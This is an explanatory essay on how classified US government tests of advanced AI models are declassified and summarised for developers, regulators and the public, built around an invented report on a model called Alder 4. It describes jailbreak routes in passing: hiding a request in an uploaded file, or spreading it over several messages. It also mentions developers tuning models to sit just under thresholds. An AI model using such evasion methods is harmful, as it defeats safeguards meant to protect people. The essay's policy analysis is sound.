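# Passing classified AI evaluation findings to regulators, developers and the public

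## What classified AI tests produce and who cannot read the results

Governments test advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a chemical weapon. In the United States and Britain, some of this testing is classified. Officials base the questions on secret intelligence, run them on secured computers and classify the results. Most of the people who need the results cannot legally read them. The company that built the model needs them to decide whether to release it, regulators to decide whether to step in, legislators to judge whether the law is good enough, and the public to decide whether to trust the model.

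When people cannot read a classified result, officials can declassify part of it, write a version for readers without access, arrange access for a few people at the company, build the secret into a tool such as a filter, brief people in private, or publish a report. How well each option works depends on what the result contains and who needs which part of it.

### What testers measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and the simplest kind is an exam. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for industry and government, published one with CAISI, the AI testing centre of the United States Commerce Department. The exam, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about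 thirty leading models, which got roughly half the questions right. The best scored about 67%. Many of the questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure can serve a good or bad purpose. The researchers found that models that flagged a question as possibly dual-use still answered it in most cases.

Testers want to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. An exam score is only indirect evidence of it. Testers can measure it more directly by giving novices a task, half of them with the model and half without, and comparing how far they get. For cyber attacks, they can have the model attack a copy of a network and count how often it gets in. These methods are still changing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published draft guidance for comment only on 24 November 2026, under the title *Towards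 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.) A reader who sees a verdict without the method therefore has to take much of it on trust.

### Why some tests are secret

Any AI test loses value once it circulates, because models learn from published text and a model that has already seen the questions will score well whether or not it has the skill being tested. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the company kept DualChem's data away from models for this reason. But a company can do that with a locked file and a contract. The government uses classification for a different purpose, formally marking information that would harm national security if disclosed.

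Grading a model's answers on a weapons test requires correct weapons information. That is why nuclear laboratories, which already hold such secrets, carried out the nuclear tests of Anthropic's model Claude. Testers may also use threat information, meaning what intelligence agencies know about a hostile group's skills and gaps, because what counts as uplift depends on what the group can already do. Publishing that information could expose its source. Publishing the results of a cyber test on a replica of a real system would show an attacker where that system is weak. The case for secrecy is less obvious for thresholds, the scores at which officials start treating a model as dangerous. A published threshold would presumably let a developer tune a model to score just under it, and would give a foreign intelligence service some idea of what American officials consider a significant capability.

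Sometimes the conclusion alone is sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, though they had not broken it. These conversations began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei names no source for most of this, but a rival that learned an attack looked feasible would know where to spend its computing power. The developers knew about this progress while the public did not, but when the government runs a test, the developer may not know the results either.

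### Classification, clearance and need to know

American officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 set out those definitions and the subjects that qualify, which include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. Nuclear weapons information falls under separate rules as Restricted Data, which is secret by law from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

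To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance is an official decision, made after a background check, that the person may receive information up to a stated level. Need to know limits a cleared person to what a particular task requires, and under the 2009 order that task must be part of a government function or assist one. For example, a machine-learning engineer with a Top Secret clearance from earlier defence work cannot see what the NSA found in her employer's model just because she holds that clearance. An official must first decide that she needs the information, and repairing a commercial product does not obviously assist a government function.

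If the official agrees and she reads the finding, any version she writes in her own words carries the same classification marking and has to stay on computers the government has approved for that purpose. Her company's code, bug tracker and training runs are on ordinary networks, so someone at the company can know about a finding without being able to use it to change the model.

### The parts of a finding

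A finding is an evaluation's conclusion about a model, together with the evidence for it. In a hypothetical case, government testers want to know whether a new model could help sabotage water supplies.

| Part of the finding | Invented example | What disclosure could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access conditions | The version of 3 March, safeguards switched off for the first run, 40 attempts per task | Mostly the company's own secrets |
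| Test items | 200 attacks on replicas of pumping-station controllers | Which equipment is weak, and how |
| Scores | 61% of attacks succeed without safeguards, 9% with them | How useful the model is to an attacker |
| Threshold | 50% without safeguards | Where officials draw the line |
| Weakness found | The filter misses a request spread over several messages | A working jailbreak |
| Confidence | High for the 61%, low for the 9%, since two people attacked the filter for three days | How thorough the testing was |

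Safeguards are the filters, training and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks, and a jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past them. The 61% score is what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, while the 9% score is what an ordinary user gets today. Testers need the developer's help to measure the first, and developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

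The version matters because developers keep changing their models, and a result for the March version may not hold for the one customers get in April. Confidence is the detail most easily lost in a short summary. It matters a lot in the invented case, where two people with three days got 9% of the attacks past the safeguards, but a determined group with three months might get far more through.

Some of the six parts are more secret than others. The developer knows its own model version without any clearance. The filter's blind spot has little to do with pumping stations, so officials might be able to pass it on without the test items, though they may not.

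### Who has to act on it

The developer can fix the model, restrict it or release it. Engineers need enough detail about a weakness to reproduce it before they can fix it, but they may need much less to restrict the model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, recounts that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. A company can comply with such a request while knowing almost nothing about the reasons for it.

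A regulator permits, orders or penalises. The United States has no dedicated licensing agency for AI, so that role falls to bodies whose powers cover it. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. An official imposing such controls wants to know the score, the threshold and how much confidence to place in both, because the company may challenge the decision.

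Legislators make law and oversee the agencies. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). For a vote like that, the quality of the testing and whether anyone acts on the results matter more than one model's score.

The last group is the public, who decide whether to trust a model, use it or object to it. An Associated Press article, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside and share the data with everyone. Car buyers can look up a crash rating without a clearance and use it without the engineering data. A similar rating might serve most users of AI models, but AI test results could show people how to cause harm, which crash ratings don't.

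### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which government testers examine models before and after release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Congressional Research Service noted that those did not provide for public transparency about the tests (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

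The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If testers typed secret questions into a model running on the developer's servers, the developer would have a record of every question, so the model has to run on government machines. The developer then loses the logs it would normally study when something goes wrong, and depends on what the testers choose to pass back.

NIST's announcement does not specify what a developer receives after a classified test. NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and that evaluators from across government regularly provide feedback through a body called TRAINS. The wording does not make clear whether that feedback goes to the developers or stays among the agencies.

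TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is a taskforce that the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department (with ten of its national laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Together they develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. These agencies, rather than CAISI, hold most of the secret knowledge that the tests need. The centre's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing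 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name. This suggests that CAISI deals with the companies while other agencies handle the classified side, though neither page states this division explicitly.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers the release of frontier models, the most advanced ones. It gave three departments 60 days to carry it out: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The section names the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only as one of the agencies to be consulted.

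Clause (a) requires them to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation, not a model's skill with pathogens or nuclear weapons. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST is not among those listed for consultation.

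Read strictly, the order lets the NSA director choose the threshold but does not explicitly specify who applies it to individual models. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no qualified outsider could then catch an error. The director probably does do both in practice. The federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the models, with cleared agencies keeping the final say, because these centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money.

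The section mentions sharing results only in the same clause, which refers to "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not say what counts as appropriate, who decides, how soon results must be shared, or in how much detail. Giving one cleared employee a full classified report would satisfy the clause, but so would telling a developer a single sentence by phone. The clause does not list Congress or the public as recipients. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that hears nothing cannot sue under clause (a).

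"As appropriate" is stock drafting language, and the same section also uses it for which officials to consult. The phrase allows for generous sharing as much as for none. But the order is more specific about information flowing the other way. Clause (b) calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections for the models that developers hand over.

Clause (b) sets up a voluntary framework with three elements. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access. And they can help to choose those partners. The 30 days thus run up to the early release and not to the public launch. (A separate part of the order, section 2, creates a clearinghouse for software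 vulnerabilities, now called GOLD EAGLE.)

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably could not have ordered one anyway because, as writers at Just Security point out, a compulsory scheme would need a basis in statute and the order invokes none.

### What has happened since

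The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed who may see it among the things outsiders could not determine. Officials may therefore have written a criterion for "as appropriate" that is not public.

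Meanwhile, the voluntary scheme has become more coercive. The Center for American Progress, a firm opponent of the administration, calls it a licensing system in all but name, citing the export controls on Anthropic and the held-back launch of GPT-5.6. VandeHei does not share that opposition and praises the government's handling of the encryption scare, but he describes the scheme in much the same way. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the result resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, an assessment under clause (a) can be grounds for a decision against the company as well as technical advice, which gives the company a much stronger reason to want to read it.

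By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) covers the wider effort to replace the term "AI", of which the new name was part. That day, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its evaluation results, according to the same article on ABC News.

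The centre has stopped publishing its verdicts on particular American models, but it still publishes guidance on how to test models and respond to incidents. In October it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA, and marked it for unrestricted sharing. The document sets out voluntary practices for handling cases where AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing.

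Britain gives this work to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the civilian science ministry. Its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and draws on the security agencies for expertise. Early in 2024 the institute said that it was not a regulator, and that it would publish selected results but withhold its detailed methods and anything sensitive for national security. British secrecy rules have their own levels and vetting, but they shut out uncleared engineers in much the same way. In Britain, one civilian institute deals with the developer, tests the model and publishes what it can, whereas the American order gives an intelligence agency control of the cyber threshold.

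## How officials decide what can be declassified

Before an uncleared engineer can read any part of a classified finding, an official with the right authority must decide, in a declassification review, that the part does not need protection. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, sets the rules for most secrets. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), the National Archives body that supervises the secrecy system, signed a new list of exemptions from automatic declassification in August 2026. The office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), on appeals, cites the order as its authority.

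### What the government may classify

An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which is written permission to make the initial decision that something is secret. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

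The condition about ownership and control matters most for AI, because a model's weights, training data and filter design belong to the company that developed it. Lending government testers a copy of the model probably doesn't change that, though "under the control of" leaves some room for argument once the copy is on a government computer. The government can classify the test results, however, because it produced them.

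As a result, the same fact can be secret in one person's hands and not in another's. If a developer's own staff discover that their filter ignores uploaded files, they can discuss it openly, but a cleared employee can't if she learned it from NSA testers who discovered and classified it. A developer that expects classified testing therefore has a good reason to test thoroughly beforehand and keep dated records, so that it can later prove what it already knew. A developer testing under a government contract is in a weaker position, because the government can classify work that others produce for it. If an employee of such a contractor thinks she has found information that needs classifying, she must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

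The subject categories for classification are unlikely to prevent officials from classifying an evaluation finding, because one of them covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. That could include almost any result about a capable model.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. So they can't classify a terrible safeguard score just because it would embarrass the developer, or a badly designed test just because it would embarrass the NSA. But these bans depend on motive, and an improper motive would be very hard for outsiders to prove because almost any cyber finding also has a respectable reason for secrecy.

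The order also allows classification by compilation. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that meets the standard for secrecy. This complicates AI testing because agencies will test many models against the same threshold, and each released result narrows down where that threshold is.

### An invented report

The report below, the model Alder 4 and its developer are all invented. NSA testers gave Alder 4 a set of 60 secret cyber tasks, once with its safeguards removed and once with them on. The order requires the agency to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. A portion is typically a paragraph but can be a single sentence.

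| Portion | Invented text | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and conditions | Alder 4, version of 4 May. We tested it first with safeguards removed, then with safeguards on. | Unclassified | These are the developer's own facts, and the government has announced that it runs such tests |
| Test items | The 60 tasks are attacks on replicas of control systems in American ports. Nine copy methods that a CIA source attributed to a foreign group. | Top Secret | Shows where ports are weak and could expose the source |
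| Score without safeguards | Alder 4 solved 21 of 60 tasks. | Secret | Tells a thief how useful a stolen copy would be against real systems |
| Score with safeguards | Alder 4 solved 4 of 60 tasks. | Secret | Tells an attacker that the public version is worth trying |
| Threshold | A model that solves 15 of 60 tasks with safeguards removed is a covered frontier model. | Secret | Lets a developer tune a model to score 14, and shows rivals what worries American officials |
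| Weakness | The filter reads what users type but not the files they upload. In all four successes, we put the request in an uploaded file. | Confidential | Works as a jailbreak until the developer fixes it |
| Confidence | High for the 21, low for the 4, because one team had only five days to attack the filter. | Confidential | Shows how hard the testers looked |
| Designation | Alder 4 is a covered frontier model. | Unclassified | The developer needs to know this to take part in the voluntary framework |

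The whole document is Top Secret because it takes the marking of its most sensitive portion, the test items. A developer's employee with a Secret clearance could not read the full document, even though the other seven portions are Secret or lower.

The marking on the weakness is the easiest to dispute. The damage would come from attackers learning about the flaw, and telling the developer would reduce that damage. But declassification applies to everyone, and the order has no procedure for declassifying something for one company. To give the sentence about uploaded files only to the developer, an agency could declassify it and then mark it as controlled unclassified information, which the agency may share only with approved recipients under handling rules.

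Compilation could reveal the threshold, for example. Suppose officials declassify Alder 4's score of 21 and later declassify another model's score of 13, along with the fact that the second model is not covered. Anyone can then work out that the threshold is between 14 and 21. A few more results would reveal the exact number, even though nobody had released it.

### The review, portion by portion

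The reviewer first finds out who classified each portion. The analyst who wrote the Alder report probably made few decisions herself and applied a classification guide, in which an official with original classification authority lists what is secret on a subject, at what level and for how long. Agencies reported having 1,661 people with that authority, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The analyst can't undo a marking she took from the guide. Only the official who made the original decision can, or that official's successor, a supervisor of either, or someone with written authority to declassify. If the guide makes all scores secret, releasing Alder's score also raises the question of whether to release the next model's.

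Next, the reviewer checks whether each portion still meets the standard for secrecy. If it doesn't, the order requires officials to declassify it. The answer can change quickly. For example, once the developer has fixed the upload flaw in every copy it runs, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret, but by then the developer no longer needs to be told about it.

Other agencies then review their own information. In the invented case, the CIA supplied the source behind nine tasks, and the NSA can't declassify the CIA's information. When someone requests a document containing another agency's secrets, the agency holding it must refer the request and the document to the originator. For historical records at the National Archives, an agency that doesn't respond to a referral within a year can lose its claim to keep the information classified. The order sets no such penalty for a slow response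 about a new document.

The reviewer can now remove or reword what remains secret. When secrets are a small part of a document, the order requires classifiers, when practical, to put them in a separate addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. Intelligence agencies often plan for this by writing a tear-line, a version for readers with less access, at the outset. The Alder reviewer would cut the test items and any transcript that shows a port system, but she could keep the general sentence about uploaded files. She then has to read the remaining text as an adversary would, to check what the pieces reveal together.

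An authorised official signs off, and staff mark the text as declassified. Release is a separate decision, since an agency can withhold unclassified text on other legal grounds, such as trade secrets. A release is also hard to reverse. To reclassify information after an authorised public release, the agency head must approve it personally in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Recovery is nearly impossible once the text is online, so reviewers have good reason to be cautious.

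### Exceptions, shortcuts and appeals

In exceptional cases, the agency head or the senior official in charge of the agency's secrecy programme can declassify information that still meets the standard for secrecy, if they decide that the public interest in disclosing it outweighs the expected damage. A finding that a popular model can attack ports might qualify. But the decision is discretionary, the provision creates no rights that a court could review, and the official who decides works for the agency that classified the information.

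Emergency disclosure is faster. When there is an imminent threat to life or defending the homeland requires it, an agency head or designee can give classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it. The agency must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stays classified even after a recipient uses it. If attackers were using Alder 4 against ports today, the NSA could tell a few uncleared engineers about the upload flaw this afternoon. It would be much harder to call an unreleased model an imminent threat, because the developer can delay the release.

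Political leaders can also declassify information by a quicker route. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes some procedures that give Congress the final say and others that give it to the president. Under the 2009 order, the intelligence director can declassify information about sources and methods after consulting the head of the agency it came from. In July 2026, President Trump said that Pulte, the acting intelligence director, could declassify "whatever" he wants (DiMolfetta, 2026). A former official warned that careless use of the power could ruin cyber exploits or get people killed. Officials could use it to declassify an AI finding in a day, but I would not expect those using it this way to favour the findings that developers most need.

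Someone who wants a reluctant agency to release a finding has two formal options. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification they believe is improper, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. This includes people outside the agency, so a cleared employee of Alder's developer could challenge the marking on the weakness. The final appeal goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided one such challenge, from someone at the NSA. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark the portions in finer detail. Finer marking could help a developer a lot because it shows which sentences are unclassified.

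People without access can request a mandatory declassification review, which is separate from a freedom of information request and obliges the originating agency to look at the document again. The requester must describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult if its existence is secret. Intelligence agencies have to accept these requests only from citizens and permanent residents, not from companies. Alder's developer therefore could not ask the NSA for a review, though an American engineer who worked there could ask in her own name. Material that originates with the current president's White House staff is exempt, so moving AI testing into the White House could exempt more findings from review.

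### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, not the 2009 order, governs Restricted Data. The act gives the Energy Department authority over this category across the whole government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The detailed rules are in title 10, part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the department has declassified or removed from the category.

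The path is stricter mainly because the information starts out secret. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the head of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. If existing guidance doesn't settle it, the office has 90 days to decide, and until then holders must protect the material as at least Secret. Only people with authority from the Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data or remove it from a document for public release, so the NSA could not clear a nuclear finding by itself. Agencies don't have to mark individual portions, which makes it harder to see which parts a reviewer could safely keep. Restricted Data is never automatically declassified on a set date, and the interagency panel cannot hear appeals about it.

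The nuclear rules are more generous in one respect, because the department weighs the benefit to public welfare, public discussion and economic growth as part of its ordinary test, whereas the 2009 order treats public interest as an exception. Information on basic science, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and the general effects of nuclear weapons is presumed unclassified. Members of the public can also propose declassification.

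The rules are hard to apply when an AI model writes something that looks like Restricted Data, such as a commercial chatbot producing a detailed design for a weapon component. They apply to any person who generates potential Restricted Data, and "person" includes a corporation but not software, so the responsibility presumably falls on the user or the developer. Unlike the 2009 order, the act can cover information that the government neither owns nor produced. But only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice that omits the details. It is unclear how this fits with the presumption that new weapons information is secret from the start. A careful developer would secure the transcript and ask the department whether it is classified.

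Anyone planning to release potential Restricted Data must first send it to the department for review, so the developer can't safely publish the transcript to find out whether it is classified. Published material can still be classified, so showing that the model copied the text from a website doesn't prove that it is unclassified. If the transcript is already public, cleared scientists must not say whether it is accurate, so the developer can't infer anything from their silence.

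The regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information. At the extreme, a literal reading could include the weights of a model that reliably produces weapon designs. It is hard to imagine the department applying the definition to a product running in commercial data centres, but the wording does not exclude it.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set these regulations, part 1045, to expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department extends them. It included a provision to withdraw the change if the department received significant objections. If the regulations expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still keep the information secret, but there would be fewer published rules for releasing it.

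### How long reviews take

The best official figures on delay are for appeals. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that in fiscal year 2024 the interagency panel decided 14 mandatory review appeals, closed another 44 on administrative grounds and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, the queue would take about twenty years to clear, even with no new appeals. Two of the decided appeals had case numbers from 2014 and 2015.

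The 14 appeals covered 33 documents. The panel released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept the other 7 classified. So in almost four out of five documents, it released material that an agency had withheld. People choose which refusals to appeal, and some of these records concerned Laos in 1961 and the Gulf War in 1991, so this share is not an error rate for the whole system. Still, it suggests that agencies often withhold more than they need to when they first refuse a request.

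Inspectors also found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked. Most often, a document cited "multiple sources" without listing them. A reviewer who doesn't know where a secret came from can't tell which agency to consult. The inspectors examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the defence research agency DARPA, and eight had some deficiency. Three lacked specific reasons or left too much to the person using the guide. The document sample came from five agencies, four of which mainly used other agencies' secrets, so it doesn't show how well the NSA does.

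High public interest doesn't guarantee quick declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a 7,000-word summary of intelligence and 17 interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission that were still classified more than two decades after the attacks. The board, which advises the president and Congress, blames both the difficulty of these records and wider failings in the system.

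The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the government early access for at most 30 days. Earlier drafts allowed 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Resolving a new Restricted Data question could take all 90 days before anyone had begun to write a version for the developer.

Software may help officials review large volumes of records. The State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024, and the CIA has shown the declassification board several of its own tools. But old cables resemble one another, and reviewers can compare them with decades of earlier decisions. Software may help less with a finding about a new model's abilities, because there are few precedents and the hard part is judging what an adversary could do with it.

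The worst delays involve old records or agencies that refused to release something. A short finding could be cleared much faster if the agency that produced it wants to share it, and the 2009 order sets no minimum wait. The NSA could plausibly clear the sentence about Alder's upload flaw in a few days, because it contains no other agency's information. If the NSA refused, an engineer's appeal could easily still be pending when Alder 4 is retired.

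## Writing a summary for readers without a clearance

After a reviewer decides which parts of a finding can leave the classified system, someone has to write a version for readers without a clearance. Intelligence agencies have a standard format for this, called the tear-line. On paper reports, analysts put the shareable version below a line so the recipient could tear it off and pass it on.

### Directive 209

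After the attacks of September 2001, investigators found that American agencies had withheld from one another information that might have exposed the plot. Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of "Tearline" Documents*, quotes a clause of the act directing the president to have information provided in its "most shareable form", with tear-lines as the example. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The director signed it in September 2012.

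Under the directive, a tear-line gives the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. Agencies have to lower its classification only "when possible", so the tear-line of a Top Secret report may itself be Secret, and an engineer without a clearance couldn't read it. The directive says writers should aim for the broadest possible readership, but it does not explicitly extend to the public, as Aftergood points out. It does allow for readers outside the federal government, especially those with legal authority to act on a domestic threat, which describes a port authority better than an AI developer.

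The agency that produced the report writes the tear-line, normally alongside it. Some products are exempt, including the president's daily brief and finished analysis that draws on all kinds of sources. If there is no tear-line, another intelligence agency can request one and propose the wording, though the originating agency must approve it. The originating agency should answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the intelligence director. This is far quicker than a declassification appeal, but the procedure is for intelligence agencies, so Alder 4's developer would have to persuade one, perhaps the FBI, to ask on its behalf.

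The facts and judgments in a tear-line must be "consistent with the original reports". The writer may leave out eight categories of information, including source identities, covert action and material that a foreign government supplied with restrictions.

When an agency passes on an unevaluated threat against a specific American target, it must include an unclassified tear-line that rates the source's credibility, using "undetermined" if it can't judge. It must also tell recipients if that assessment changes. A similar rule would be very useful for AI findings, but there is none for reporting how hard testers tried to break a filter.

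It is also unclear whether Directive 209 covers AI evaluations. It binds the NSA but not CAISI, and a benchmark score may not count as an intelligence report. A broader rule, ODNI's *ICD 710*, requires agencies to separate sources and methods from the substance of intelligence when they restrict who may receive it, but it may not cover AI evaluations either. The NSA could follow both rules voluntarily.

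### Five ways to make a finding releasable

In the invented report, Alder 4 solved 21 of 60 secret tasks without safeguards and 4 with them. The threshold was 15 tasks without safeguards. A writer can summarize these results for readers without a clearance in several ways.

She can leave out the CIA source, the foreign group and the nine tasks based on its techniques, and keep the totals. The developer still learns how well its model did, but not whether the tasks used real attackers' techniques or were textbook exercises. A regulator doesn't know this either, which matters if the company challenges a decision by arguing that the test was unrealistic. An attacker learns that such a test exists, which the executive order had already announced, and that Alder 4 did well on it.

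Replacing numbers with bands takes more care. If the writer reports all scores in fifths, a score of 21 becomes "at least 20% but under 40%", which covers 12 to 23 tasks. The developer and the regulator then know roughly how capable the model is, but not how far it is above the threshold. If the developer's changes reduced the score from 23 to 16, neither would see any difference.

Reporting scores in bands protects the threshold. Readers who saw exact scores of 21 and 13 could place it between 14 and 21, but if they saw only the bands for those two results, they could place it only between 13 and 23. Further releases cannot narrow that range as long as every report uses the same bands. If writers choose new bands each time, the overlaps gradually reveal the threshold. If a band happens to begin exactly at the threshold, readers will eventually notice that every model above that line is covered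 and every model below it is not.

Reporting scores in bands works badly near zero. Alder's score with safeguards becomes "under 20%", which could mean anything from no successes to eleven. A developer or regulator can't tell from the band whether the filter works, but an attacker can find out by trying it.

Aggregating means reporting on several models together, for example by saying that three of the five models tested this spring were above the threshold. A regulator can see the trend but can't act against a particular company. A developer learns nothing new about its own model, though it may learn about a competitor's. If officials publish the average of two scores, a company that knows its own score can work out the other. An attacker learns that at least one of the five models is worth trying, and can try all five with little effort.

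The writer can also generalise the threat by replacing "ports" with "critical infrastructure". That term covers 16 sectors, from dams to banks, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. An attacker learns almost nothing from the broader term, but the developer no longer knows to watch for requests about port equipment, and a regulator can't tell which operators to warn.

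Finally, officials can withhold the sentence about uploaded files until the developer has fixed the filter. By then the flaw will no longer work on Alder 4, though other companies' filters may still have it. A regulator can still judge how the company responded, but too late to influence the release. The developer needs the sentence straight away.

### Two tear-lines for Alder 4

Two writers at the NSA could start from the same report and produce very different sentences:

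- Tear-line A: "Alder 4 showed significant capability in government cyber tests."
- Tear-line B: "Government cyber tests of Alder 4 found no danger while its safeguards are in place."

| Line of the full report | What a reader of A learns | What a reader of B learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testers ran it with safeguards off, then on | Nothing, since the result could come from either run | There was a run with safeguards |
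| The tasks were attacks on port systems | The tests concerned cyber attacks | The tests concerned cyber attacks |
| 21 of 60 without safeguards | The model did well, but not how well | Nothing |
| 4 of 60 with safeguards | Nothing | Something false, that no attack succeeded |
| The threshold is 15 | Perhaps that the model passed it | Nothing |
| Uploaded files get past the filter | Nothing | Something false, that the filter works |
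| Low confidence in the 4, after five days with one team | Nothing | Something misleading, because "found no danger" suggests a thorough search |
| Alder 4 is a covered frontier model | A result that fits the designation | A result that seems to clash with it |

Tear-line A is consistent with the report but gives little of its substance, and Directive 209 calls for both. Tear-line B breaks the consistency rule. Its writer could make this mistake honestly, by seeing that 4 is well below 15 and concluding that the protected model passed. But the threshold applies only to the run without safeguards, and the report sets no safe score for the run with them.

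B is much worse for the developer, who might release the model without fixing the hole. A would at least prompt the company to ask what "significant" means. Yet a reviewer who thought only about attackers might well prefer B, since a thief could learn from A that the model is worth stealing, and from B that attacking the public version is probably a waste of time. When prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary, a judge can compare the summary with the original, but no outsider checks a tear-line this way.

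A better sentence would have been "Safeguards stopped most attempts but not all, and testing was limited." It is true and reveals no source, task, threshold or jailbreak. An engineer could not repair the filter from it alone, but she would know that the filter needs work.

### How cyber threat summaries have served companies

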